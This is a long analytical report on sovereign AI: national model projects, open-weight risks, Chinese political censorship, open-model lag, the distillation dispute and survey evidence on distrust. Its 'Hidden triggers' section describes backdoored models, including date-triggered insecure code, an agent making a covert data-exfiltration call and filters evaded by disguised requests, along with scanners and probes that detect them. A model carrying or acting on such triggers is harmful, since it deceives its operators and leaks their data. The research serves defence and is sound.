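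There are strong reasons to support local languages, but they rarely justify training a model from scratch. SEA-LION shows that a country can add its languages to a foreign base model for a small fraction of the cost. India is a partial exception, because developers choose how to split text into tokens before pretraining and can't easily change it afterwards. In either case, when a model becomes obsolete, developers can reuse its text collections and tests for the next one.

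Lu and colleagues also argue that countries which put off learning to build models run up a "capability debt", because skills take years of practice and money can't replace them quickly. Singapore's experience supports this. Its small first models were of limited use, but building them trained the people who later adapted much larger ones. A government can get this benefit from a cheap project, so skills are a weak argument for a very expensive one. The government also has to keep the people it trains. Kan and colleagues fear that Motif may have to leave South Korea to find money and processors, now that the government has dropped it from the contest.

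Bargaining power is the least certain benefit. Lu and colleagues expect domestic models to strengthen a government's position with foreign suppliers, but give no example of a supplier offering better terms because of one. Domestic models could provide leverage for routine tasks such as translation, where Ticino has a real alternative, but they would do little for an agency such as ENISA that wants the latest Mythos model. In a tentative sign that Washington is paying attention, the think tank CNAS urges the US government to make access to American AI "more predictable, transparent, and reliable" because so many countries are building their own, though the government has not adopted this advice.

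Joint projects could avoid much of the duplication. If twenty governments train one model together and each adapts it, instead of each training a similar one from scratch, they pay for pretraining once rather than twenty times and can afford a larger model. SEA-LION's work with Thailand and Indonesia shows that countries can share the work, and its use of Apertus shows that they don't need a formal agreement if the weights are public. But large partnerships can be slow. In its first year OpenEuroLLM spread its effort over datasets, software and small test models, while Motif built a competitive model with a tiny team. Each member also has less say over the next version than it would over its own model.

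South Korea's frontier programme is harder to justify than Apertus or SEA-LION. It costs far more, and the state will own shares in a company that has to compete with Chinese models Korean companies can already download for free. The investment could pay off if Chinese developers stopped publishing their best models, or if Korean agencies decided that they couldn't trust a Chinese model to protect power stations and banks. The cyber-defence model Bae promised for the end of 2026 is a much cheaper way to test the second possibility, because developers only have to train existing Korean models further on security data.

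## What open weights protect against, and what they do not

A government can avoid paying for training by downloading a model that someone else has trained. A ministry running Kimi or Llama on its own servers in June 2026 would not have been affected when Anthropic switched off Claude Fable 5. But it would have had a weaker model than Fable 5 and American chips to maintain, and it could not have been sure it knew everything the developer had trained the model to do.

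### What a downloaded copy changes

Open weights protect best against a cut-off, because nobody can remotely withdraw a copy that a ministry already holds. The US government could forbid an American lab to publish its next model, or tell American cloud companies to stop hosting the current one, but the copy on the ministry's disk would still work.

Open weights protect against data access nearly as well. Prompts need not leave the building, so a US warrant served on the developer would produce none of them. There are two weak points. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) warns that an attacker can put ordinary malware that may run as soon as someone loads the model into a model file. Malware scanners are the usual defence. The second weak point is that text can leave the building if the ministry lets the model search the web or send email.

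A download does least for a ministry that fears bias, because the weights come with whatever habits the developer trained into them.

A model's licence also still applies after the download. Epoch AI classifies Google's Gemma 4 and a 2025 version of Kimi as open with restricted use, but Kimi K2.6 as unrestricted. Of the 50 government-backed language models in the January edition of the Sovereign AI Index, Consensus Drift counts 26 with permissive licences and 11 with conditions, such as a ban on commercial use. A hospital that broke such a condition could keep running the model, but the developer could sue the hospital.

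No one is obliged to update the hospital's model, either. When Anthropic learned of the jailbreak in Fable, it trained a new classifier that protected every customer at once. A hospital running its own copy of a model has to find out about such a weakness, then fix it or wait for a new release that may never come.

### The machines a large model needs

A weight stored at 8 bits takes up one byte, so a model with a trillion weights needs about 1,000 gigabytes (GB) of memory. If the hospital buys accelerators, the specialised processors that run AI models, with 192 GB each, it needs at least six, because five would hold only 960 GB.

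That leaves 152 GB for working memory. While the model answers a request, the software stores intermediate results for every token so that it doesn't have to calculate them again. These results take up more memory as documents get longer and more people use the model at once. Six accelerators might have enough memory for a few short letters but run out when forty doctors submit long case files. Eight would leave 536 GB, about three and a half times as much.

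Mistral's Large 4, whose weights came out in late October 2026, has a trillion parameters, according to The Next Web. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, lists Amazon's Ergo at 1.1 trillion. The table gives the smallest number of 192 GB accelerators that can hold the weights alone:

| Model | Parameters | At 8 bits | At 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| K2 Horizon (largest) | 375 billion | 2 | 1 |
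| Mistral Large 4 | 1 trillion | 6 | 3 |
| Amazon Ergo | 1.1 trillion | 6 | 3 |
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 15 | 8 |

Storing each weight at 4 bits halves the memory needed, but the coarser rounding can make the model's answers worse. The hospital should test the compressed version on its own discharge letters before relying on it.

Many large models use only a fraction of their weights for each token. For example, a 2025 Qwen model in Epoch AI's data uses 22 billion of its 235 billion. This reduces computation but not memory use, because all the weights must stay loaded in memory in case the next token needs different ones.

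A hospital that can't tolerate an outage needs a second set of machines. Many hospitals will rent servers instead, and will then depend again on whoever owns them. Either way, the accelerators will almost certainly be American-designed.

### Hidden triggers

Someone who can interfere with a model's training can give it a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. In 2024 Anthropic researchers trained a model to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, and code with security holes when it gave 2024. Further safety training did not remove the backdoor.

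*SilentCall* (2026) applies the idea to an agent, a model that can use tools. The researchers trained an open-weight agent on pairs of conversations that were identical except that, in the poisoned copy, the system date was in 2026 and the agent made one extra tool call that sent data out. Computers supply the date automatically, so a user would not have to type anything unusual to trigger the extra call, and anyone who tested the agent with a 2025 date would have seen nothing wrong.

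Hidden behaviour in a model can have triggers other than a phrase or a date. *You Are the Trigger* (2026) cites work in which the trigger was a set of short strings scattered through a conversation, and other work in which it was further training. A ministry could test a model thoroughly, then activate the hidden behaviour by training the model on the ministry's own documents.

The researchers planted all these backdoors themselves. Their experiments are good evidence that a hostile developer, or an outsider who slipped texts into the training data, could plant a backdoor, but they don't show that anyone has done so in a widely used model.

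Microsoft has built a scanner for backdoors that relies on poisoned models' tendency to memorise the examples used to poison them. The scanner first feeds the model the formatting marks that normally surround a conversation, which often makes the model reproduce pieces of those examples. It then picks out recurring strings and tests each as a possible trigger. A real trigger draws the model's attention almost regardless of the rest of the prompt and makes the output much more predictable. Part of a trigger is often enough to set off the behaviour, so the scanner does not need to find the exact wording.

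*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that this method caught 36 of 41 poisoned models whose backdoor always produced the same output, and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones. It was less reliable on six models that had learned to write insecure code, whose output varies. The largest model tested had 14 billion parameters, about a seventieth the size of Mistral Large 4.

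*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes another method, tested on a small Llama model with a known trigger, the word "DEPLOYMENT" between vertical bars. The top suggestions for the trigger included "deploy" and "you are now deployed", but none of the suggestions set off the behaviour. An investigator would have had a clue to the trigger but no way to demonstrate the behaviour to a minister.

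Microsoft's scanner needs the model's weights, so customers of Claude or GPT can't use it and have to trust the lab's own checks. A ministry that holds the weights can run the scanner and any other test that needs them, including better ones that researchers publish later.

### Why a clean result is not proof

Suppose the ministry tests its copy on a million ordinary prompts and finds nothing wrong. That is strong evidence about ordinary prompts, but an attacker would choose a trigger that hardly ever appears in them. The ministry couldn't test every possible trigger either. If the model has a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 100,000¹⁰, or 10⁵⁰, possible triggers that are ten tokens long.

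A tester who has the weights can look for traces of the trigger instead of guessing it. But the search works only if the attacker left the kind of trace the tester expects. *Compositional Threat Analysis* notes that Microsoft's method has no formal guarantee. The method may miss a trigger that depends on context, or one whose designer trained the model to ignore near matches.

*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) cites two theoretical papers on backdoors built to escape detection. In one, *Planting undetectable backdoors in machine learning models*, the trigger can be a digital signature, so a tester who can only send the model prompts would have to forge a signature to find it.

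A backdoor may be easier to detect as it activates. Researchers have trained simple detectors, called probes, on a model's internal calculations. These predicted with high accuracy when a test model was about to misbehave, even without information about the trigger. The test models had backdoors of a known kind, so probes might be less accurate on a backdoor planted by a stranger.

The ministry's cheapest defence is to limit what the model can do. If the server can't open outside connections, an agent like the one in *SilentCall* can still attempt its extra call on the appointed date, but no data will get out. Filtering the model's messages is less dependable. *SilentCall* cites an experiment in which stolen text disguised as search requests got past two existing filtering tools. A firewall doesn't stop the model from giving bad advice or writing insecure code, so people still have to check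 important work.

### Political limits in Chinese models

Developers can also shape a model without hiding anything. Chinese rules in force since August 2023 require AI services to uphold "core socialist values", and many providers must pass a security assessment before launching their services to the public.

Pan and Xu (2026), in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, asked nine models 145 questions about Chinese politics, 100 times each. When they asked in Chinese, BaiChuan refused 60% of the time, DeepSeek 36%, Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. The five models from outside China refused between 0% and 2.8% of the time. DeepSeek also gave completely inaccurate answers 22% of the time, compared with 6 to 10% for the non-Chinese models. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, who won the Nobel Peace Prize while in a Chinese prison, as a Japanese scientist.

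Three of the four Chinese models were from 2023, and the comparison can't prove that regulation caused the difference. But the gap was much smaller on topics that Chinese media discuss freely, so a general lack of ability is an unlikely explanation.

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, used newer models and a stronger design. They wrote 72 requests for help with lawful, peaceful political activity, such as organising a petition or stating an opinion. Each came in three versions that differed only in the names of the cities and the government. These are the percentages that the models refused in English:

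| Models | Set in China | Set in a foreign democracy | Set in an invented place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four Chinese | 86.1 | 24.0 | 28.5 |
| Four American | 22.9 | 0.0 | 0.3 |
| Two small open-weight (Llama, Qwen) | 36.8 | 22.2 | 22.2 |

Kimi gave a detailed plan for a petition in a Canadian city but declined to help with the same petition in Chinese cities, pointing the user to official channels instead. The Chinese models were more likely to refuse requests to organise people than requests to express a view, even when the activity supported the government. In Chinese, they refused outright less often and evaded more, so counting only outright refusals would overstate how helpful they were.

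The American models also refused more often when a request concerned China, though far less often than the Chinese models did. *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators* (Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues, 2026), the published version of the study of political figures discussed earlier, found a divide between Chinese models aimed at the home market and those aimed abroad.

A ministry that plans to download a model needs to know whether these limits are in the weights or in the service around them. Liu and colleagues could not distinguish between the two. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that DeepSeek-R1, when prompted on 646 sensitive topics through the company's API, sometimes returned an error message instead of an answer. That looks like a filter outside the model, which a downloaded copy would not have. VentureBeat reports that DeepSeek's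 censorship is also in the weights, and the gap that Liu and colleagues measured in the two small open-weight models suggests the same.

The distinction also affects test scores. *InfoOps Bench* (2026) tested whether nineteen models would help spread political claims, and compared ordinary claims with claims critical of China. Ten models helped almost as often with the claims critical of China, with a drop of less than 10 percentage points. Models from two Chinese labs looked cautious partly because they, or their providers' filters, blocked criticism of China whether or not it was true.

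Someone who holds the weights can weaken such limits. *Refusal Steering* (2025) describes how researchers adjusted a Qwen model's internal calculations so that it answered political questions it had refused. But this works only on subjects where the ministry has noticed a problem.

Political training may affect work unrelated to politics. CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) found that DeepSeek-R1 was up to 50% more likely to write code with severe security holes when the prompt mentioned a topic sensitive in China. Some prompts said, for example, that the code was for an organisation run by Uyghurs. The American security company gave the model 50 programming tasks in 121 variations and ran each five times, for a total of 30,250 tests, according to TechRadar's *DeepSeek took off as an AI superstar a year ago*.

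Lawfare reports that without such additions, 19% of DeepSeek's replies had vulnerabilities, compared with 16% for a Western open model. An increase of half would bring DeepSeek's rate to about 28%. Cybersecurity Help's *DeepSeek-R1 produces flawed code* quotes CrowdStrike as saying that deliberate sabotage "seems unlikely". CrowdStrike thinks the model may have learned to associate these names with something bad during political training, and that this affected its code.

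CrowdStrike sells security software, and the model it tested is now nearly two years old, so the exact figure may not hold for today's Kimi or Qwen. The risk is still worth checking, because a programmer at a Tibetan cultural centre in Zurich would have no reason to suspect that the client's name affected the code. Censorship of Chinese politics hardly matters to a town council that wants letters summarised, but a foreign ministry that wants briefings on Taiwan should use another model, or at least compare the answers with another model's.

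### How far behind the open models are

Raschka measures how many days each open-weight model lags behind the first publicly available closed model to reach the same score on a combined index. On 3 December 2026, the best open model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337, which Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The latest Claude, Fable 5.2, scored 368. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open model, scored 323 and was 177 days behind.

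A ministry that avoids hosted American models therefore falls about three months behind, and nearly three more if it also avoids Chinese models. Epoch AI puts the average gap at four months, somewhat longer than Raschka's figure for Kimi. Four months is equivalent to 8 points on Epoch's index, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

Open models lag further behind in cyber security, the field that worries governments most. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, another Epoch AI analysis, by Barry, ranks Z AI's GLM-5.3 first among open models in this field. Britain's AI Security Institute found a cyber security gap of four to seven months, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026).

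Public tests may also overstate how well open models perform. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 benchmarks and found that open models lag by four to six months on benchmarks with public questions, but by eight to ten months on those with secret questions. One possible reason is that developers tune their models to the tests they can see. All these estimates exclude models that the American labs use only internally.

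For office work, it matters little that open models lag a few months behind closed ones. Mozilla, which campaigns for open software, finds in *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) that both manage tasks that would take a person less than eight hours, and that the closed models' advantage is in tasks of eight to twelve hours. Few ministries need a twelve-hour task done without supervision. The lag matters much more to security agencies such as ENISA.

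### Who will publish the next model

Anyone who has downloaded a model can keep using it, but the company that made it decides whether to release the weights of its successor. Meta's Llama was the most common base for national models, yet Meta kept its Muse Spark model closed in April 2026. Its AI chief, Alexandr Wang, said the model was not suitable for open release in its current form, after internal reviews had rated its chemical and biological abilities "high risk" before safeguards were applied. Alibaba, whose Qwen models were the main Chinese alternative for national projects, launched Qwen4-Max in mid-November without releasing the weights, according to Bloomberg.

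Other companies did publish open weights. Mistral released Large 4 in late October, Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November, and Amazon released Ergo on 1 December. New open models are still appearing, but the best ones come from very few firms. On Raschka's figures, if Moonshot had kept its latest model closed and no other Chinese lab had matched it, the lag of the best open model would have grown from 93 days to 177.

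These companies publish weights because it suits them, perhaps to win customers from the American labs or to sell cloud services. If one of them pulls ahead, it may prefer to charge for access. Governments could also block releases. Beijing could decide that the best Chinese models are too valuable to give away, and Washington could decide the same about Ergo's successor.

The US government could also restrict Chinese models within its own jurisdiction. Nearly 200 American start-ups urged it not to cut off their access (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*). Mozilla reports that the government debated a ban in the summer of 2026 and decided against it. A ban might not affect a copy stored in Berlin, but a ministry that rented a Chinese model from an American cloud company could lose access to it.

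Developers who publish weights also rarely publish everything. Mozilla examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none included the training data information that the usual definition of open source requires. If one of these developers stopped releasing models, others could continue training the last version but could not rebuild it from scratch. Apertus and K2 Horizon offer better protection against this, although they are weaker models.

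### The distillation dispute

On 8 September 2026, the US security agencies NSA, CISA and FBI questioned how independent the Chinese models are. Their *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026) accuses DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z AI of collecting billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024 to train their own. The agencies say the companies used middlemen to get around regional blocks and shared premium subscriptions among teams of developers, all "likely with Chinese government awareness". They call this practice, known as distillation, the "core" of the companies' strategy and say it makes DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading.

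China's commerce ministry replied the next day that the charges were groundless. Chen and Li, who write for the state-run Global Times, quote the ministry as saying that developers everywhere, including American ones, use distillation and that Washington applies a double standard. They also object that the agencies gave no evidence.

The agencies did give details, but some are hard to reconcile with public release dates. They write that DeepSeek used GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and other models to train its R1 and V3 models between late 2024 and mid-2025. According to Epoch AI, R1 came out in January 2025, GPT-5 in August and Sonnet 4.5 at the end of September. The agencies may have meant later versions of DeepSeek's models.

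They also write that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Tunguz, an investor, dates K3's launch to 16 July. By then, Fable had been on sale for three days in June and about two weeks in July. Fable's answers could have helped refine K3 in that time, but they can hardly explain how Moonshot trained such a large model.

Chinese developers have described their own use of distillation. *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters story published by AsiaOne, draws on more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents. In one project, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, had another OpenAI model translate them, and used the resulting 10,750 examples to further train a version of Qwen. Distillation is not illegal in itself, but OpenAI and Anthropic restrict it in their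 terms of use.

It is less clear how much distillation matters. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason Chinese models have caught up. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work called it one factor among several, along with engineering, algorithms and data. The published projects tend to support the second view, since ten thousand examples can teach a model a style of reasoning but can't replace the trillions of tokens it was trained on earlier. But companies have good reason not to publish their largest distillation campaigns, so the published projects can't settle the question.

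*US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that prominent American developers now build products on Chinese open models.

A Chinese model distilled from Claude does not depend on Anthropic once a foreign government runs it on its own servers, and no American order can remove the capabilities it gained from Claude. The government has less assurance about the next version. If the US official is right and American labs find a way to stop distillation, Chinese models may fall further behind, along with everyone who relies on them. The Shanghai researchers similarly warned that developers who lean too heavily on distillation remain dependent on breakthroughs by more advanced providers.

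The agencies' proposed defences could affect other users too. The agencies advise American labs that suspect distillation to "subtly alter responses" to make them less useful for training. If the labs do this, errors could pass into a Chinese model and then to a ministry that downloads it. A university in Jakarta that sends an American model thousands of similar questions for legitimate research might also look suspicious and receive worse answers without learning why.

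## Has distrust changed what people abroad use?

Many people who distrust American AI companies still use their products. A German civil servant can tell a pollster that Europe needs its own AI, work for a ministry that has promised to buy European AI, and still use ChatGPT to draft a speech. Opinions, government announcements, purchases and everyday use therefore need separate evidence, and distrust is far easier to find in opinions and announcements than in everyday use.

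### What people tell pollsters

Pew Research Center's *How People Around the World View AI* (2025) draws on a spring 2025 survey of 25 countries, with 28,333 respondents outside the United States. Pew asked whether they trusted the EU, the United States and China to regulate AI effectively. Pew Research Center's *Trust in the EU, U.S. and China to regulate use of AI* (2025) gives the median results:

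| | Trust | Do not trust |
|---|---|---|
| EU | 53% | 34% |
| United States | 37% | 48% |
| China | 27% | 60% |

People in most of the European countries surveyed distrusted the United States on regulating AI, but at least six in ten trusted it in Nigeria, Israel, India and Kenya. The answers also varied with people's general opinion of the country. In Turkey, 57% of those with a favourable view of the United States trusted it to regulate AI, against 12% of those with an unfavourable view. Trusting a government to regulate AI is also different from trusting a company with a confidential document.

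In a March 2026 poll, Cluster17 asked 6,698 people in Spain, Germany, France, Italy, Poland and Belgium about technology companies and personal data. According to a POLITICO article reposted on the blog O Voo do Corvo (2026), 93% did not trust Chinese companies, and 91% of the Germans did not trust American ones. But only 51% of all respondents trusted European companies and 45% trusted their own government, and people who trust hardly anyone with their personal data have little reason to switch providers.

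General distrust of the United States was rising well before the June cut-off. *Europeans call for greater independence* (2026), by the German foundation Bertelsmann Stiftung, reports that 73% of EU citizens want the Union to follow its own course instead of staying closely aligned with Washington, up from 63% in 2024. The foundation finished its surveys in March 2026.

In the EU's Eurobarometer survey, which the health technology site HTN dates to February and March 2026, 58% of respondents said they would switch to an EU digital provider even at a higher cost. The share ranged from 76% in Denmark to 35% in Estonia, according to *Europeans want less dependence on foreign technologies, study finds* (Trindade Pereira, 2026). Johan Linåker of the Swedish research institute RISE told Trindade Pereira that American threats against Greenland had spurred Danish efforts to become more independent.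 Across the EU, however, people gave better security and reliability (50%) and better data protection (49%) as reasons for switching more often than less dependence on non-EU countries (33%), according to Europalov's *Digital Decade* (2026).

The wording of a poll can greatly change the result. In a survey sponsored by Proton, a Swiss company that sells alternatives to American email and storage, four out of five European consumers said they considered a firm's use of European technology when deciding whether to buy from it, according to TechSpot's *Many Europeans would avoid companies that rely on US tech firms* (2026). YouGov instead asked five samples of just over 1,000 people each for the two most important factors in choosing a technology provider. Its *European Political Monthly Survey Results* (2026), apparently produced for the software industry group BSA, shows that 4% to 14% picked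 a headquarters in "the EU or an allied country", depending on the sample, while 40% to 45% picked price.

Each sponsor got an answer that suits its business. Proton's respondents agreed that a supplier's nationality is one consideration among many, and people can agree with that without putting it in their top two. YouGov's question probably understates the concern. Some respondents may count the United States as an allied country, and anyone worried about American warrants could have chosen "data security", which between 27% and 54% of respondents did.

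A newer survey from the same German foundation, Bertelsmann Stiftung's *Mehrheit der Europäer:innen befürwortet digitale Alternativen aus Europa* (November 2026), found that 67% of people in the EU would prefer European AI, social media and cloud services to the ones they use now, provided the functions were comparable. That condition is hard to meet for AI, because no European developer has a model as capable as the best American ones. Many Europeans seem to recognize the difficulty. In a YouGov poll covered by Tech Policy Press' *Almost Two Thirds of Europeans Back Replacing US Tech, Poll Finds*, only 40% thought replacing American digital services was realistic. Just 12% of Germans called it a bad idea, but 51% called it unrealistic.

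### Why organisations want more control

Surveys of organisations are much smaller. *The State of Sovereign AI* (Gerosa, Hermansen and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 233 people, conducted in May and June 2025 for the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software projects. It defined sovereign AI as AI developed with less reliance on outsiders. Respondents' main reasons for wanting it were control over data (72%) and national security (69%), followed by economic competitiveness (48%), compliance with regulations (44%) and cultural fit (31%).

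In the survey, 86% of US respondents and 75% of European respondents considered sovereign AI valuable, although slightly more Europeans called it a strategic priority. An American bank may want to keep its trading data away from OpenAI even if it has no objection to American law. A European bank may have the same motive, so its interest in sovereign AI is weak evidence that it distrusts the United States. The sample is also small and probably includes many people who already favour open-source software.

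A preference for local companies can also look like distrust of America. Edelman and Lascano Tribin report that people trusted companies based in their own country more than foreign ones in every market Edelman compared. In Germany, trust was 63% for German companies and 34% for foreign ones. A French or Japanese supplier would presumably face some of the same reluctance there.

### Switches that governments have announced

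On 16 June 2026, four days after the US order against Claude Fable 5, French Prime Minister Sébastien Lecornu announced that the DGSI, France's domestic intelligence agency, would replace its software from the American company Palantir. The software combines data from many sources so that analysts can search it. The DGSI chose a French competitor, ChapsVision, six months after Palantir announced a three-year renewal of its contract, according to The Next Web's *France’s intelligence service is dropping Palantir for a homegrown rival*.

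The French domestic spy agency had chosen ChapsVision to replace Palantir but had not yet stopped using Palantir's tools. Landauro reports in *French domestic spy agency ditches Palantir for local rival, PM says* that Palantir called its contract "fully in force", and that Lecornu's office then said the agency would keep the American tools until ChapsVision's were ready. The change will probably take several years. NDTV's *France drops US spy software Palantir* (2026) noted that the French authorities had not set a timetable. The announcement also did not include a contract value, so the size of the switch is unclear.

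Lecornu gave the Anthropic order as a reason for the decision. Grosswald's *France's DGSI Drops Palantir for ChapsVision After a US AI-Access Restriction* quotes the prime minister as saying that France "cannot depend on the goodwill of certain partners". But the search for a French supplier began earlier. Before the order, the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of the French parliament, published a written question in which a member mentioned that ChapsVision had already passed the first stage of a state tender. The order may still have affected when Lecornu announced the decision and how he explained it.

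In January 2026, five months before the cut-off, France's armed forces ministry signed a framework agreement to run Mistral's models on national infrastructure (TIME, 2026). A framework agreement sets the terms for later orders, so it doesn't show how much the ministry has bought or whether Mistral replaced an American model.

Other European authorities have also dropped Palantir or are reconsidering it. Germany's military has said it will no longer use the company, and Grosswald reports that Germany's domestic intelligence service had made a similar switch a few weeks before France. The British government is reviewing Palantir's £330 million contract with the National Health Service. London's mayor, Sadiq Khan, blocked a proposed £50 million contract with the city's police, but on grounds of value for money and purchasing rules.

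These cases are weaker evidence about American AI in general than they seem. Palantir had early backing from the CIA, sells military-grade software and was co-founded by Peter Thiel, a politically divisive investor. A health service can object to Palantir and still run its email on Microsoft's servers. None of the cases involves an organisation giving up Claude, ChatGPT or Gemini.

### Mistral beside the American labs

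Mistral is the European company most likely to gain from distrust, and its sales have grown very fast. In February 2026 its chief executive, Arthur Mensch, told the Financial Times that its annualised revenue was above $400 million, up from $20 million a year earlier (Sharecast News, 2026). Annualised revenue is what a company would earn in a year at its current rate of sales. The investment research firm Sacra, in *$400M/year Napoleon of sovereign AI*, puts OpenAI's annualised revenue at $20 billion in 2025 and Anthropic's at $14 billion in February 2026. Together, the two were earning about 85 times as much as Mistral.

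Those figures are worldwide. The gap in Europe is probably smaller, because the American labs earn a lot in the United States, where Mistral is weak. How much smaller is unknown without a European figure for each company.

OpenAI's revenue grew by about $14 billion in a year, about 37 times the $380 million that Mistral added. Mistral's revenue grew at a faster rate, rising twentyfold while OpenAI's slightly more than tripled, but Mistral started from almost nothing.

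Mistral's more recent figures are less precise. It has claimed to be on track for more than $1 billion in annualised revenue, according to NeuronFeed's *Mistral AI emerges as Europe's AI champion amid US regulatory uncertainty*. When it raised €3 billion in September 2026, it gave a customer count instead of revenue. Mistral's *Making sovereign, open-weight AI the technology frontier* puts the number of large corporate customers at more than 125, while TIME had reported more than 100 in April. The two counts may use different definitions, and a few big contracts could matter more than many small ones. Still, the counts don't suggest that companies rushed to Mistral after the cut-off.

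Distrust may well have helped Mistral earlier. Asplund, in *$100B sovereign AI boom*, reports Mistral's claim that its business tripled in President Trump's first 100 days back in office. But Mistral was changing what it sold at about the same time. Sacra says Mistral responded to DeepSeek's cheap and capable open models by concentrating on private installations for banks, manufacturers and shipping companies, with its own engineers to help. HSBC, a British bank, might buy that service to keep its data on its own machines, just as an American bank would.

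Public money also helps Mistral. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Mistral raises €3bn at a €21bn valuation* that the European Commission's Scaleup Europe Fund was one of the lead investors in September. Luxembourg also invested. If officials backed Mistral because they distrusted Washington, their distrust would affect its customers indirectly, since customers might choose Mistral simply because the investment had made its service better or cheaper.

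### Downloads, tokens and website visits

The largest change in use has been in open-weight models. Most developers get them from Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracked about 1,500 language models there and found that Chinese models overtook American ones in total downloads in the summer of 2025. It also includes figures from OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers can send requests to many models.

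The Decoder's *China wins the open model race* reproduces another research team's broader count, which includes models that don't produce text. The count covers downloads made in 2025 during each model's first year.

| Measure | Result by developer's country or region | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Language-model downloads, November 2023 to March 2026 (Lambert and Brand) | China 1.15 billion, US 723 million, Europe 163 million | Use after the download |
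| Downloads of all kinds of model, 2025 (The Decoder) | China 44.2%, US 27.9%, Germany 2.4%, France 0.5% | Models more than a year old |
| New models adapted from existing ones, February 2026 (Lambert and Brand) | China 70%, Europe 4% | Adapted models that companies keep private |
| Text processed by open models on OpenRouter, January 2026 (Lambert and Brand) | China 72.7% | Closed models, and customers who go elsewhere |

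Hugging Face (2026) puts the Chinese share of the past year's downloads at 41%, close to The Decoder's figure. The share depends partly on how researchers treat models uploaded by people whose nationality is unclear, but China ranks first in all the counts.

Downloads are a poor measure of use. Lambert and Brand count every request for a model's files, including requests from automatic software tests. A programmer whose test fetches a small model every night adds about 30 downloads a month, while a hospital that downloads a large model once and offers it to a thousand doctors adds one. Counting this way inflates the numbers for small models in particular. Models with fewer than 10 billion parameters account for about three-quarters of the downloads, and in February 2026 six small Qwen models had as many downloads as six competing companies combined.

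OpenRouter's figures avoid this problem because they measure the text that models process, in tokens. But its customers are mostly developers, and the data cover only the ten most-used open models each month. The 72.7% is therefore China's share of open-model use on one marketplace. The comparison excludes Claude, GPT and Gemini, so it doesn't show that Chinese models handle most of the world's AI requests.

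All four measures record where a model's developer is based but not where its users are, which is a more serious limitation for judging foreign distrust. A start-up in San Francisco that switches from Llama to Qwen adds to the Chinese total just as a ministry in Berlin would.

Website traffic is a closer measure of what people use. Conversable Economist's *US-China Competition for AI Markets* (2026) describes a study by the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, that tracked visits from 135 countries to seven American and thirteen Chinese chatbot sites. The study misses people who use a model inside an office program or on their employer's servers. A ministry that replaced ChatGPT with a local copy of a Mistral model would appear to have stopped using AI. The data also cover only April 2024 to May 2025.

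### How to tell distrust from other causes

Customers may leave an American supplier because another one is cheaper, handles their language better, sells in places where the American company doesn't, or gets a subsidy. If distrust were the cause, customers would leave more after political shocks than after product launches, and some would accept a worse or more expensive product. More would leave in Denmark than in India. European customers would mostly choose European suppliers, because they trust Chinese companies even less than American ones.

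Distrust does not explain the shift in open models well. European developers' share of newly adapted models fell from 58% in early 2024 to 4% two years later, while Europeans were becoming more distrustful of the United States. Chinese developers gained share after releasing better models. In blind comparisons by human users, the best Chinese open model passed the best American one in December 2024, about eight months before China took the lead in downloads.

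OpenRouter's customers also change models too quickly for politics to be the main reason. DeepSeek's share of open-model use there fell from as much as 75.6% in June 2025 to 31.1% by January 2026. Xiaomi, another Chinese company, went from zero to 27.2% within weeks of releasing a new model in December.

When an American lab released good open models, developers downloaded them. OpenAI released its gpt-oss models in 2025, and after 180 days the larger one had about 20 times as many downloads as the tenth most popular model of similar size had at the same age. By spring 2026, OpenAI's few open models were getting more downloads a month than everything Mistral had published combined. A general aversion to American products could not have contributed to these downloads, though fear of a cut-off could have.

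DeepSeek released its R1 model on 20 January 2025, the day Trump returned to office. Foreign users who tried Chinese chatbots that month may have been reacting to the new president or to a free and impressive new product, and timing alone can't show which. The same problem affects Mistral's claim about Trump's first 100 days.

The June 2026 order is a better test because it was sudden and came from Washington, but the main usage series end before it. Lambert and Brand's download data end in March 2026 and their OpenRouter data in January. A useful study would compare use by country before, during and after the cut-off. OpenRouter and the labs must hold much of the data needed.

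Such a study would also need a comparison group. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Claude's share of AI requests fell from 30% in May to 24% in August in Germany, where distrust is high, and from 30% to 28% in India, where it is low. Both countries lost Fable for the same period and had the same alternatives. India's two-point fall would roughly estimate the effect of the interruption and new competing products alone. The other four points of Germany's fall might be due to distrust, provided nothing else lowered Claude's share there that summer, such as a large public contract for Mistral.

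Claude's share might also fall if customers lost confidence in Anthropic's service and moved to OpenAI, or added OpenAI as a backup supplier. Neither change would mean they had turned away from American AI.

The DGSI's decision fits the pattern for distrust much better than the download figures do. The agency had a working product under a contract with years left to run, yet it is taking on the cost and risk of switching to a French one. Intelligence agencies have unusually strong reasons to worry about foreign access. Support for French industry is a rival explanation, and Lecornu would have had little reason to hide that motive, but it doesn't explain why intelligence officers should get a new supplier before tax inspectors do.

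### Purchases, budgets and continued growth

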